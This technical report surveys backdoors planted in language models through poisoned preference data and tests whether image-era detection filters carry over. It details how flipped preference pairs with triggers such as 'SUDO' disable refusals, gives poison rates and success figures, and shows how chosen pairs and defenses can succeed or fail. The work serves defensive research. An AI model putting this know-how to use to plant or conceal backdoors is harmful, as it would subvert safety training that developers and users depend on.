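# Detecting backdoors planted through poisoned preference data: which defenses from image models carry over

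## How preference training works and how a trigger gets into it

A backdoor is a behavior planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The model behaves normally otherwise, so ordinary testing rarely finds it. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, and most detection methods date from that work. Language models also go through preference training, which image classifiers lack. Developers collect judgments about which of two responses is better and train the model to favor the better ones. Anyone who supplies some of those judgments can use them to plant a backdoor.

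Suppose a company pays annotators to help train its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. Each annotator writes a prompt that asks for something harmful, reads two responses from the model and marks the safer one as better. But one annotator ends some prompts with a secret word and marks the more harmful response to those prompts as better. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated this annotator by altering a public set of human judgments. With enough altered examples, the language models they trained still refused harmful requests but complied when the secret word followed the request, even on topics the training data had not covered.

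The secret word is the trigger, though a trigger can also be a phrase or some other feature of the input. The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants.

### Backdoors in image classifiers

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first attacked a classifier for handwritten digits. They copied some training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and added the copies to the training set, labeled as a digit the attacker chose. They did this for all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The classifier's error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. On images with the bright pixel, it gave the attacker's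 digit at least 99.91% of the time.

Their second classifier identified US traffic signs, and the trigger was a patch about the size of a Post-it note. The classifier labeled more than 90% of stop signs with the patch as speed-limit signs. The group then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the classifier labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A user who checked this classifier on held-out pictures would have seen nothing wrong, because none of those pictures contained the patch.

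Researchers designed most of the defenses for a setting with a small visible patch, a single target class, and a training set in which every example has one class label.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

Preference training usually comes after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. More training may follow. The agent pipeline in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) uses SFT, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

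The unit of data is the preference pair: a prompt x with two responses, one labeled chosen (y_w, for "winner") and the other rejected (y_l, for "loser"). To turn such pairs into a training signal, developers need a theory of how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response to a prompt has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of a person preferring one response to another depends on the scores like this:

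P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / ( exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂) ) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. The whole derivation below depends on this property.

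A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to supply these scores. Developers typically take the SFT model and add a layer that outputs a single number. Training then minimizes

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

averaged over the dataset, which pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one.

The dishonest annotator's pairs go through the same procedure. On an ordinary harmful prompt, the reward model learns to score the refusal above the harmful answer. When the same prompt ends with the secret word, the harmful answer is labeled as the better one. If there are enough of these pairs, the reward model also learns to score the harmful answer above the refusal when the secret word is present.

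### RLHF: optimizing against the reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates responses to prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the language model to make higher-scoring responses more likely.

Left unchecked, this process tends to go wrong. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and the language model can collapse into a few answers that happen to score well. Developers therefore penalize drift away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before preference training. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the probability under the reference model. RLHF looks for the π that maximizes

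E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probability distribution π has moved from the reference distribution π_ref. It is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over responses drawn from π. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

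### DPO and the implicit reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it from the RLHF objective in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A family of backdoor detectors relies on the quantity this derivation produces.

Start with the objective for a single prompt x and write out the KL term. The task is to maximize the average, over responses y drawn from π, of

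r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization, now of the average of

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β

Since r/β is the log of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the first logarithm:

log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) ) )

The denominator is the reference model's probability, inflated for responses with high reward and deflated for those with low reward. It is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not add up to 1. Call its sum over all possible responses Z(x):

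Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

Dividing the denominator by Z(x) gives a proper distribution, p(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x). In terms of p, the quantity to minimize is

KL( π ‖ p ) − log Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, but not on π, so training cannot change it. That leaves the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore p itself:

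π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

In this form, the equation recovers a reward from a trained model and its reference. The reward is β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The first part is the implicit reward, which shows which responses the training favored.

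Nobody can compute the leftover term in practice, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. For two responses to the same prompt, nobody needs to. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, β log Z(x) is the same number in both, and it subtracts away:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ]

Putting this difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

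L_DPO = −E( log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] ) )

where the average runs over the preference pairs. The reward model has dropped out, and so has PPO. What remains is an ordinary classification loss on the language model's own probabilities.

Suppose, for example, that β is 0.1 and that preference training has made a refusal 20 times more probable than under the reference model, and a harmful answer 20 times less probable. The natural log of 20 is about 3, so the implicit rewards are about +0.3 for the refusal and −0.3 for the harmful answer, a gap of 0.6 in favor of refusing. If a trigger reverses both ratios, the gap becomes −0.6, in favor of the harmful answer.

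The unknown Z(x) term cancels only between responses to the same prompt. Adding a trigger makes a new prompt with its own Z(x), so a response's implicit rewards with and without the trigger can't be compared directly. A detector can instead compare the gap in implicit reward between two responses on the clean prompt with the gap between the same two responses on the triggered prompt, because the unknown term cancels within each gap.

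Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024) observe in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* that the same interpretation applies to any model fine-tuned from a known reference, not only one trained with DPO. A defender can therefore compute the log-ratio for a model trained with PPO or with SFT alone.

Poisoning takes the same form under DPO. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, put a trigger at the end of the prompt and swapped the two labels. In their preference-poisoned models, a lower β made the backdoor stronger. The gradient of the DPO loss suggests how the model learns the exception. Rafailov and colleagues show that a pair has more influence on training the more strongly the implicit reward ranks its two responses against their labels. At the first step the model equals its reference, so all implicit rewards are zero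 and every pair has the same weight. As the clean pairs teach the model to favor refusals, it starts to rank the flipped pairs against their labels, and their weight rises. It should stay high until the model has learned to treat the trigger as a special case.

### Four assumptions behind the image defenses

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that detecting backdoors requires assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photo collection, without changing the labels. Adding a hat to pictures of other things then pushed the resulting classifier toward "cat". A classifier trained on the original ImageNet can behave similarly, answering "tennis ball" when a tennis ball is added to a picture. Mathematically, a trigger is one more feature that predicts a label. Any defense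 must therefore depend on an assumption about how planted features differ from natural ones, and later sections examine four such assumptions behind the image defenses.

1. Poisoned examples stand apart from clean ones in the model's internal representation, in the gradients they produce or in their loss. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look within each class for a small group whose activations (the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input) lie away from the rest. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, work from activations too.

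2. A small pattern flips any input to the attacker's class. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, search for the smallest such pattern for each class in turn. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) spells out the unstated premise of that search, which is that a patch able to fool a clean classifier has to be large, whereas real triggers are small.

3. The triggered output is always the same. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend an incoming picture with a series of others. A clean handwritten 8 turns into various digits as the blend changes, but an 8 with the trigger keeps coming out as 7, the attacker's choice.

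4. The backdoor sits in separable parts of the network. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, remove neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs. Gu and colleagues had earlier found groups of neurons in their traffic-sign classifier that fired only when the patch was present.

These assumptions were reasonable for the common kind of image backdoor, but they didn't hold for every kind. *BadNets* included a variant in which the trigger made the model classify each digit as the next one up, so the output still depended on the input.

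### What changes when the data are preferences

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) summarizes a multi-year US intelligence research program on backdoor detection. One finding was that techniques that work on images often fail on language. The program began with image classifiers and later added text classifiers and language models. Its language-model rounds centered on pretrained and instruction-tuned models, so the finding applies only indirectly to poisoned preference data.

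The label in a preference dataset ranks two responses. Tran and colleagues' method begins by sorting the training set by class, but a preference dataset has no classes. In the backdoored reward models in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), the trigger is in the prompt, which both responses share, and it reverses only which response scores higher. A defender therefore has to decide what counts as an example: the prompt, the chosen response, the rejected response, or some difference between the two responses.

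Honest orderings are also noisy, which *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) attributes to hard judgments, a shortage of experts and systematic differences among annotators. A reward model that Rando and Tramèr trained on unaltered data agreed with the human label on only about 73% of clean test pairs. A filter that flagged every pair on which such a model disagreed with the annotator would therefore flag more than a quarter of an honest dataset of the same kind. Filtering for harmful content is no better, since data for training refusals is supposed to contain harmful requests and harmful answers.

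A preference ordering also specifies less about what the model should output than a class label does. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained two language models with DPO after poisoning 10% of the preference pairs. The trained models favored the attacker's response on 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned training pairs, but their ASR on held-out prompts was only 30% and 7%. The paper suggests this may be because the loss rewards a gap in probability between the two responses, not a high probability for either. A model can widen the gap by making the rejected response less likely while the chosen one remains improbable. A defender who measures rankings could therefore reach a different conclusion about the same model than one who samples text.

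Open-ended output also makes triggers harder to find in language models. A defender can try each of a digit classifier's ten possible answers as the attacker's target, but can't list every response a language model might write. When the attacker's aim is to switch off refusals, the triggered responses to a question about burglary and one about forged documents may have no sentence in common. Both responses comply with the request, but recognizing compliance takes a human reader or another model. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) lists the unknown target among the main obstacles to trigger inversion in language models, the search for an input pattern that makes a suspect model misbehave on any prompt.

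Triggers in text consist of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. A pixel can get slightly brighter, so a search over images can follow the gradient toward a pattern that works. A search over text can't do this directly because there are no intermediate values between tokens. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of candidate triggers of k tokens at roughly 30,000 to the power k, which is 27 trillion for three tokens. It also reports that some tokens cause false alarms because they are strongly and naturally associated with the output under suspicion. A search for triggers that make a model comply could turn up ordinary phrases that make any model more compliant.

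It is less clear whether preference training puts a backdoor in separable parts of the network, as some defenses from image models assume. The traffic-sign classifier had to learn from scratch to recognize a yellow square and answer wrongly. In RLHF, annotators compare responses written by a model that is not yet safe, so the model can produce harmful text before the poisoning, and the backdoor only has to control whether it refuses. The image results don't show how much of a network such a backdoor occupies, or whether it shares neurons with the ordinary decision to refuse.

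In RLHF, the poison must pass through the reward model before it reaches the language model. The annotator chooses prompts and labels, but during PPO the language model writes new responses and the reward model scores them. The language model learns the backdoor only if triggered prompts appear again at this stage (Rando and Tramèr assume that developers reuse the same prompts), it produces harmful responses to them, and the reward model scores those responses highly. DPO has no such intermediate step, so a flipped pair changes the language model's probabilities directly. A defender of an RLHF pipeline therefore has two models to examine, and the backdoor may appear in only one of them. At the lower poison rates in Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the trigger already reversed many of the reward model's rankings while the language model trained against it stayed safe, so testing only the language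 model can miss poisoned preference data.

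## The poisoned datasets and models on which detectors are tested

To test a detector, researchers need models and datasets with known backdoors. They also need clean ones made the same way, to measure how often the detector raises false alarms. Few such test cases exist for preference training, and most are built from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. That part contains about 42,500 preference pairs in which people chose the less harmful of two responses.

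### A backdoor planted through RLHF

Rando and Tramèr used this dataset to poison the versions of LLaMA-2, a family of language models from 2023, with 7 and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B). Their trigger was the word "SUDO" at the end of the prompt. They tested the reward models on about 2,200 held-out pairs, with and without the trigger, and counted how often the response the annotator had preferred got the higher score.

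Altering 0.5% of the pairs (212 pairs) reduced accuracy with the trigger present from about 75% to 44%, averaged over the two sizes. Without the trigger, every reward model's accuracy stayed between 73% and 77%.

| Poison rate | 7B reward model, accuracy with trigger | 13B reward model, accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
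| 4% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

A model that reversed all of the clean 7B model's judgments would agree with the annotators about 27% of the time. The poisoned 7B model's agreement falls to that level at a poison rate of 10% and nearly reaches it at 5%, which is why more poison has little further effect.

Poisoning the language model took a much higher poison rate than poisoning the reward model. Rando and Tramèr ran PPO against the 7B reward models and had the resulting language models answer 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger. A clean reward model scored the answers with the trigger removed from the prompts, so only the answers could change the score. The backdoor appeared at a poison rate of about 5% in both sizes of language model and was stronger at 10%. It also appeared at 3% when they ran PPO for two epochs (passes through the data)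 instead of one, or when they altered only prompts about murder, though the murder backdoor had limited effect on other topics.

The published results for these models are rewards, so anyone using the models as test cases still has to measure the ASR. The most heavily poisoned models may also be damaged in ways that have little to do with the trigger. In the sample outputs, both 10% models answer harmful requests that lack the trigger with only three dots, while the less poisoned models answer in words. A detector could react to these replies and be credited with finding a backdoor.

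Rando and Tramèr also left the poisoned pairs in the SFT data. They write that the attack works with clean SFT data too, but a later experiment makes this less certain. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, 2026) poisoned the stages separately in newer models, Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. Poisoning only the reward model's data had almost no effect on the language model, even at a 5% poisoning rate. When they poisoned the SFT data as well, all but the smallest model learned the backdoor.

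One possible reason is that the SFT data in this experiment included 4,500 examples that taught refusals, so a model with clean SFT data may seldom have given a harmful answer for the reward model to reward. In any case, a detector that catches Rando and Tramèr's models could be reacting partly to traces of poisoned SFT. Poisoned SFT can't fully explain the backdoor, since they also trained 7B models with poisoned SFT alone, and the trigger did not work on new prompts and topics.

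### The five competition models

The best-known public test set comes from a contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure machine learning, where teams searched language models for hidden triggers. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe how they made the five models. All are LLaMA-2 7B, trained with the same RLHF procedure on the same harmlessness data. Each has its own trigger:

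- CalatheaOrnata and ILoveAppleJuice are readable words run together.
- GlobalWarmingIsReal! is a sentence without spaces.
- SpyL4bb mixes letters with a digit.
- The remaining trigger consists of digits and punctuation.

The organizers also released a clean reward model and 42,500 preference pairs, and held back another 2,300 for scoring. On the validation prompts, the models' answers received average rewards between 1.9 and 3.3 without a trigger, and between −5.1 and −12.1 with the right trigger.

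The organizers used a poison rate of 25% to make sure that every backdoor was strong. That is five times the rate Rando and Tramèr needed for PPO and fifty times the rate they needed to mislead a reward model. If the rate applies to the 42,000 training pairs, about 10,500 of them contain the trigger, compared with 210 at 0.5%. Someone screening the dataset could find the trigger by counting unusual strings at the ends of prompts.

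The high poison rate probably also changes the model in a detectable way. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, and training adjusts the embeddings of the tokens in its data. The two highest-placed teams guessed that the embeddings of such frequent trigger tokens would have changed unusually much, and narrowed their search by comparing embeddings across the five models. A defender with a single suspect model can't make this comparison, and at a realistic poison rate the change may be too small to detect.

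A detector that fails on these five models is therefore unlikely to work on a backdoor from 5% poison, but one that succeeds may still miss it. The set also has no clean language model, so it can't provide a false positive rate on its own. Even without the trigger, random strings lowered one model's average reward from 2.8 to −0.5, so a search on that model could easily turn up strings that cause harmful answers but are unrelated to the planted backdoor.

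### Backdoors planted through DPO

Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned the same harmlessness data, 42,537 pairs by their count, and trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on it with DPO. They tested each model on 200 prompts. GPT-4 rated the answers to triggered prompts from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a clean reward model measured how much worse the answers became when the trigger was present.

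When the poisoned pairs were chosen at random, the backdoor became effective at poison rates of about 4 to 5%, much as under PPO. The group then simulated a better-informed attacker, who first trains a model on clean data and then alters the pairs with the largest margin in implicit reward between the chosen and the rejected response. On Llama 2, after five epochs, altering 0.5% of the pairs this way produced an average harmfulness rating of 3.42. Random poisoning produced 2.26 at the same rate and reached 3.43 only at 4%.

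The headline 0.5% figure fits Llama 2 best. On Mistral and Gemma, selected poison at 0.5% had a clear effect by the reward measure, but a weaker one than random poison at 4%. At 1%, selected poison beat random poison at 4% on Mistral and roughly matched it on Gemma. Selection may also help only against DPO. When Rando and Tramèr altered the pairs that a clean reward model ranked as most harmful, the poisoned reward models were about the same as those trained with randomly chosen poisoned pairs.

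The pairs with the largest margins differ between models. Llama 2's top pairs had almost no overlap with those of the other two models, while Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%. An attacker who doesn't know which model the developer will train may therefore choose the wrong pairs. A defender who wants to inspect the high-margin pairs should rank the data with the model being trained.

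A backdoor's strength depends on the training settings as well as the data. In Llama 2 with 0.5% selected poison, the rating rose from 2.09 after two epochs to 3.42 after five. β also affects the backdoor, so two models with the same poison rate can have backdoors of very different strength.

Results also differ between studies. Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned DPO data at random. With clean SFT data, their attack on Qwen3 1.7B reached an ASR of 92.8% at a 1.5% poison rate and 100% at 2%. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, where the trigger is the topic of AI and the planted behavior is a negative opinion of it, the ASR stayed limited on both models even at a 10% poison rate. The models, triggers, payloads (the planted behaviors) and scoring methods all differ, so nobody can say which accounts for the gap. A detector's results at "5% poison" mean little without the ASR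 of the model it was tested on.

Baumann applied Rando and Tramèr's attack to DPO and three related methods in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*: identity preference optimization (IPO), Kahneman-Tversky optimization and odds ratio preference optimization. Baumann questions how robust all four are. Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *GREAT* that triggers don't have to be fixed strings, using a DPO backdoor that responds to anger in the user's message.

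### Payloads other than harmful answers

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) trained 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, including the largest preference-poisoned models in the literature. It poisoned only the DPO stage and left SFT clean, so any backdoor must come from the preference data. One set of experiments altered 3% of HH-RLHF to make the models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. Another altered 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on several qualities, to make answers less helpful, truthful or honest, or worse at following instructions. The usual trigger was an ordinary question, "What do you think?", at the end of the prompt.

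In the first set of experiments, averaged over the four targets, the trigger raised the share of answers that mentioned the target by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5 14B but by less than one point in Yi-1.5 9B. A detector that labels the Yi model clean is therefore hardly wrong, even though the model was trained on poisoned data. Model size didn't predict vulnerability. Larger Qwen-2.5 models tended to be more vulnerable, but the larger of the two Yi-1.5 models was less vulnerable than the smaller one.

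Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and found a roughly log-linear relationship, in which each additional percentage point of poison multiplies how often the target appears by about the same factor. The fits are mostly close, with R² values (1 is a perfect fit) between 0.71 and 0.99, but they are less reliable as forecasts. For Qwen-1.5 14B and Tesla, the fitted line gives a frequency below 10% at a poison rate of 3%, but the main experiment measured an increase of about 65 points at that rate.

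The strength of the backdoor depended heavily on the trigger. In Llama-3 8B, "SUDO" raised mentions of Tesla by 97 points, while "please" raised them by only 7 and "What do you think?" by 6. Test sets that use strange strings as triggers may therefore contain stronger backdoors than the same amount of poison would produce with everyday wording.

Some triggers also worked in forms that were not in the training data. Fu and colleagues trained models to give worse answers when the prompt stated that the year was 2024 or 2025, and the models did the same for 2026 and 2027. An evaluation that credits a detector only for recovering the exact training trigger would count "2027" as a failure, even though that trigger activates the same backdoor.

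They also compared preference-training methods on Llama-2 7B. IPO, a variant of DPO designed to reduce overfitting, was the most resistant, with an average attack score of 22.7 against 30.0 for DPO. A variant designed for noisy labels did little better than DPO, at 28.6. This may be because poisoned labels, unlike random labeling errors, consistently favor the same behavior when the trigger is present.

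In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) inserted new preference pairs instead of altering existing ones. The planted responses mention a target, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative light. The researchers poisoned 1% of a dataset drawn from Reddit and 4.6% of the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, and also added planted responses to the SFT data. They then trained FLAN-T5 XXL, an 11B model, with three rounds of Best-of-N. In each round, the model generated 32 responses to each prompt and was trained on the one the reward model scored highest.

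The attack counted as successful if at least 10% of the final model's top-ranked responses mentioned the target as intended and this share had grown over the rounds. It succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and sentiment. For positive mentions on HH-RLHF, the share was at least 95% for every target. The reward model gave an early sign of the outcome, as the attack failed in all but one of the cases where that model preferred the planted response to the original less than about 83% of the time.

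This attack uses no trigger word, and the poisoned models often bring up the target whatever the user asks, so it is not a backdoor by this report's definition. Trigger inversion has no trigger to recover from these models, and ordinary testing could expose the behavior. The attack is more useful for testing methods that screen datasets, because the planted responses closely resemble the originals and their prompts contain no odd string.

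### Newer and larger models

The LLaMA-2 models appear to be the newest and largest public collection of preference-poisoned language models. Sanderson and colleagues released their code but not their models. Fu and colleagues published code and promised to release the poisoned data, so a defender who wants a poisoned 32B model would have to train one.

The newest large collection, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), relies on SFT instead. It contains about 800 backdoored models, built on six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The payloads include switching off refusals, labeling harmful prompts as safe and giving negative answers. For every configuration, the group also trained a matching model without the poisoned examples, which is needed to measure the false positive rate fairly.

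A model labeled as backdoored doesn't necessarily have a working backdoor. Among the models meant to stop refusing harmful requests when the trigger is present, the strongest backdoor in Llama-3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 82%, but the strongest in Qwen3 4B reached only 22%. The strongest in Gemma-3 12B reached 79%, but that model also complied with 45% of harmful requests without the trigger.

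It is uncertain how far results on these models apply to poisoned preference data. Sanderson and colleagues found that DPO or PPO on clean data after poisoned SFT brought the attack success rate close to zero, and that the backdoor came back if they poisoned the preference data too. The stage at which the poison enters affects how a backdoor behaves, and it may affect how easy the backdoor is to detect.

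The table lists the main test cases. All but the last use poisoned preference data.

| Test case | Training and models | Poison rate | Trigger | Payload | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | SFT, then PPO; LLaMA-2 7B and 13B | 0.5–10% | Fixed string | Harmful answers | Code and the main models |
| Rando and colleagues | SFT, then PPO; five LLaMA-2 7B models | 25% | A different fixed string in each model | Harmful answers | All five models, clean reward model, data |
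| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO; Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, all 7B | 0.1–10% | Text at the end of the prompt | Harmful answers | Code |
| Fu and colleagues | DPO; 22 models, 0.5B to 32B | 3% or 5% in the main tests | Mostly an ordinary question | Mentions of a target, or worse answers | Code; poisoned data promised |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | SFT, then Best-of-N; FLAN-T5 11B | 1% or 4.6% | None | Praise or criticism of a target | The original datasets |
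| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | DPO; Pythia and Qwen | 10% | AI as a topic | Negative opinion of AI | The original dataset |
| Sanderson and colleagues | SFT, then DPO, PPO or both; Llama-3 8B, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | Up to 5% of preference pairs | Fixed sentence | Harmful answers | Code; models withheld |
| Hughes and colleagues | SFT only; six base models, 1B to 70B | 1–10% | Words, phrases, topics and styles | Harmful answers, wrong safety labels, negative answers | About 800 models and code |

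## Screening preference data with filters built for images

A defender who has the preference data can try to remove the poisoned pairs before the final training run. Most filters for this come from image classification and work the same way. The defender trains a throwaway model on the suspect data, uses it to compute each example's activations, gradient or loss, removes the examples that look unusual and trains again on the rest.

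### The filters and their results on images

The spectral-signature method of Tran and colleagues has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data and record a late layer's activations for each image, which gives one vector per image.
2. Take one class at a time and subtract the class's average vector from each image's vector.
3. Find the top singular vector of these centered vectors, which is the direction in which they vary most.
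4. Score each image by the square of its centered vector's projection onto that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects, and retrain from scratch.

Suppose an attacker adds a few hundred pictures of planes to the training set, each with one odd pixel and the label "bird". The "bird" class then contains two groups. If their averages are far enough apart, the line between them is roughly the direction of greatest variation, and the planes get the highest scores. Tran and colleagues prove that this works when the squared distance between the averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. The distance this guarantee requires grows as the poison gets rarer, from about 11σ when ε is 5% to about 35σ when it is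 0.5%. They did not try to optimize the constant, so the method can succeed at shorter distances.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, the method left at most seven of the 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000, and the trigger had almost no effect on the retrained classifier. But it doesn't catch every image backdoor. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the filter flagged 135 images in a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. For most of the class pairs tested, it caught none of the 100, even though the researchers had told it which class to search. They attributed this to how little the poisoned images were separated from the rest of the class.

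Activation clustering, from Chen and colleagues, also goes through the data class by class. It compresses each example's activations to about ten numbers and splits the class into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means returns two groups even when the class is clean, so the defender has to check whether either one is poison. The most reliable check was to train a new model without the suspect group and have it classify the removed examples. If the group consists of stop signs labeled as speed limits, the new model classifies most of them as stop signs. The method found nearly all the poison in sets of handwritten digits and traffic signs, and all of it in the training data for a small text classifier for movie reviews.

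Nobody seems to have published a test of activation clustering on poisoned preference pairs. The method's final check would also be less informative on these pairs. Each pair has only two possible orders, so the only sign of poisoning a new model can provide is disagreement with the label, and it disagrees with many honest labels too.

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) filters training examples by their gradients. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's parameters. At intervals during training, the method picks a set of central examples in each class, assigns every other example to the nearest one, and drops any central example that has no others assigned to it. On CIFAR-10, this defeated several attacks and lowered accuracy only slightly. Most of those attacks had no trigger and altered each poisoned image individually,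 which Yang and colleagues say is why the poisoned images' gradients were isolated from one another.

Older loss filters remove the examples with the highest loss, on the theory that a model struggles to fit wrong labels. Newer ones remove the examples with the lowest loss, because backdoored examples can be easier to fit than clean ones. A model learns a trigger that always predicts the same class more easily than it learns what a cat looks like. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, planted nine kinds of image backdoor in CIFAR-10 at a 10% poison rate. In every case the average loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, and in six cases the average loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

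Li and colleagues warn against simply deleting low-loss examples, because some poisoned images keep a high loss and a few of the attacks need only 50 or 100 images to succeed. Their method widens the gap in loss between poisoned and clean examples by pushing any example's loss back up when it falls below 0.5. It then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and trains the model to unlearn them, which brought the attack success rate on images close to random guessing. The method relies on all the triggered images having one target class, and nobody appears to have tested it on preference data.

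### Spectral and gradient filters on poisoned DPO data

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested spectral, gradient and loss filters on language models they had poisoned through DPO, always at a 5% poison rate. Theirs seem to be the only published tests of these filters on a backdoor planted through preference pairs.

The spectral filter used Mistral 7B and computed the top singular vector over the whole dataset. It was tested on the last two layers separately, each time removing the 10% of pairs that scored highest. The poisoned pairs did not separate from the clean ones, and the filter failed to remove them.

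The gradient test grouped the pairs by their last-layer gradients in a Llama 7B model, first into five clusters and then into ten, at epochs two, three and four. A few clusters were mostly poisoned pairs, but each held only one to five pairs. The dataset contained about 2,100 poisoned pairs, so removing those clusters would have made almost no difference. This tested the idea behind Yang and colleagues' method but not the full procedure, which repeatedly drops isolated examples during training.

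### A DPO loss filter is already an implicit-reward detector

Write m for the implicit-reward margin of a pair (chosen minus rejected). In terms of m, the DPO loss for the pair is

L = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))

The loss depends only on m and falls as m rises. It is 0.44 at a margin of +0.6, 0.69 at zero, and 1.04 at −0.6. Sorting a dataset by DPO loss therefore reverses the order produced by sorting it by margin. High-loss removal deletes the pairs whose labels conflict most strongly with the model's ranking, and low-loss removal deletes those whose labels match it most strongly.

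The filter's result depends on which model supplies the margins and when they are computed. Before DPO begins, every pair has a loss of 0.69, so a filter can do no better than chance. Flipped pairs should have a high loss early in training and a low loss once the model has learned the trigger.

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the two models favored the attacker's response on only 6.5% and 1.3% of the poisoned pairs before DPO, and on nearly all of them afterwards. A high-loss filter applied to the finished model would probably miss such pairs.

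Pathmanathan and colleagues ran their loss filters on a Mistral model, removing 10% of the pairs each time. They tried three kinds of poison: random pairs, pairs chosen for a large margin under a clean model, and pairs chosen by the direction of their gradients. Removing the pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison in all three cases. Removing the pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the margin-selected poison but did poorly on the other two kinds.

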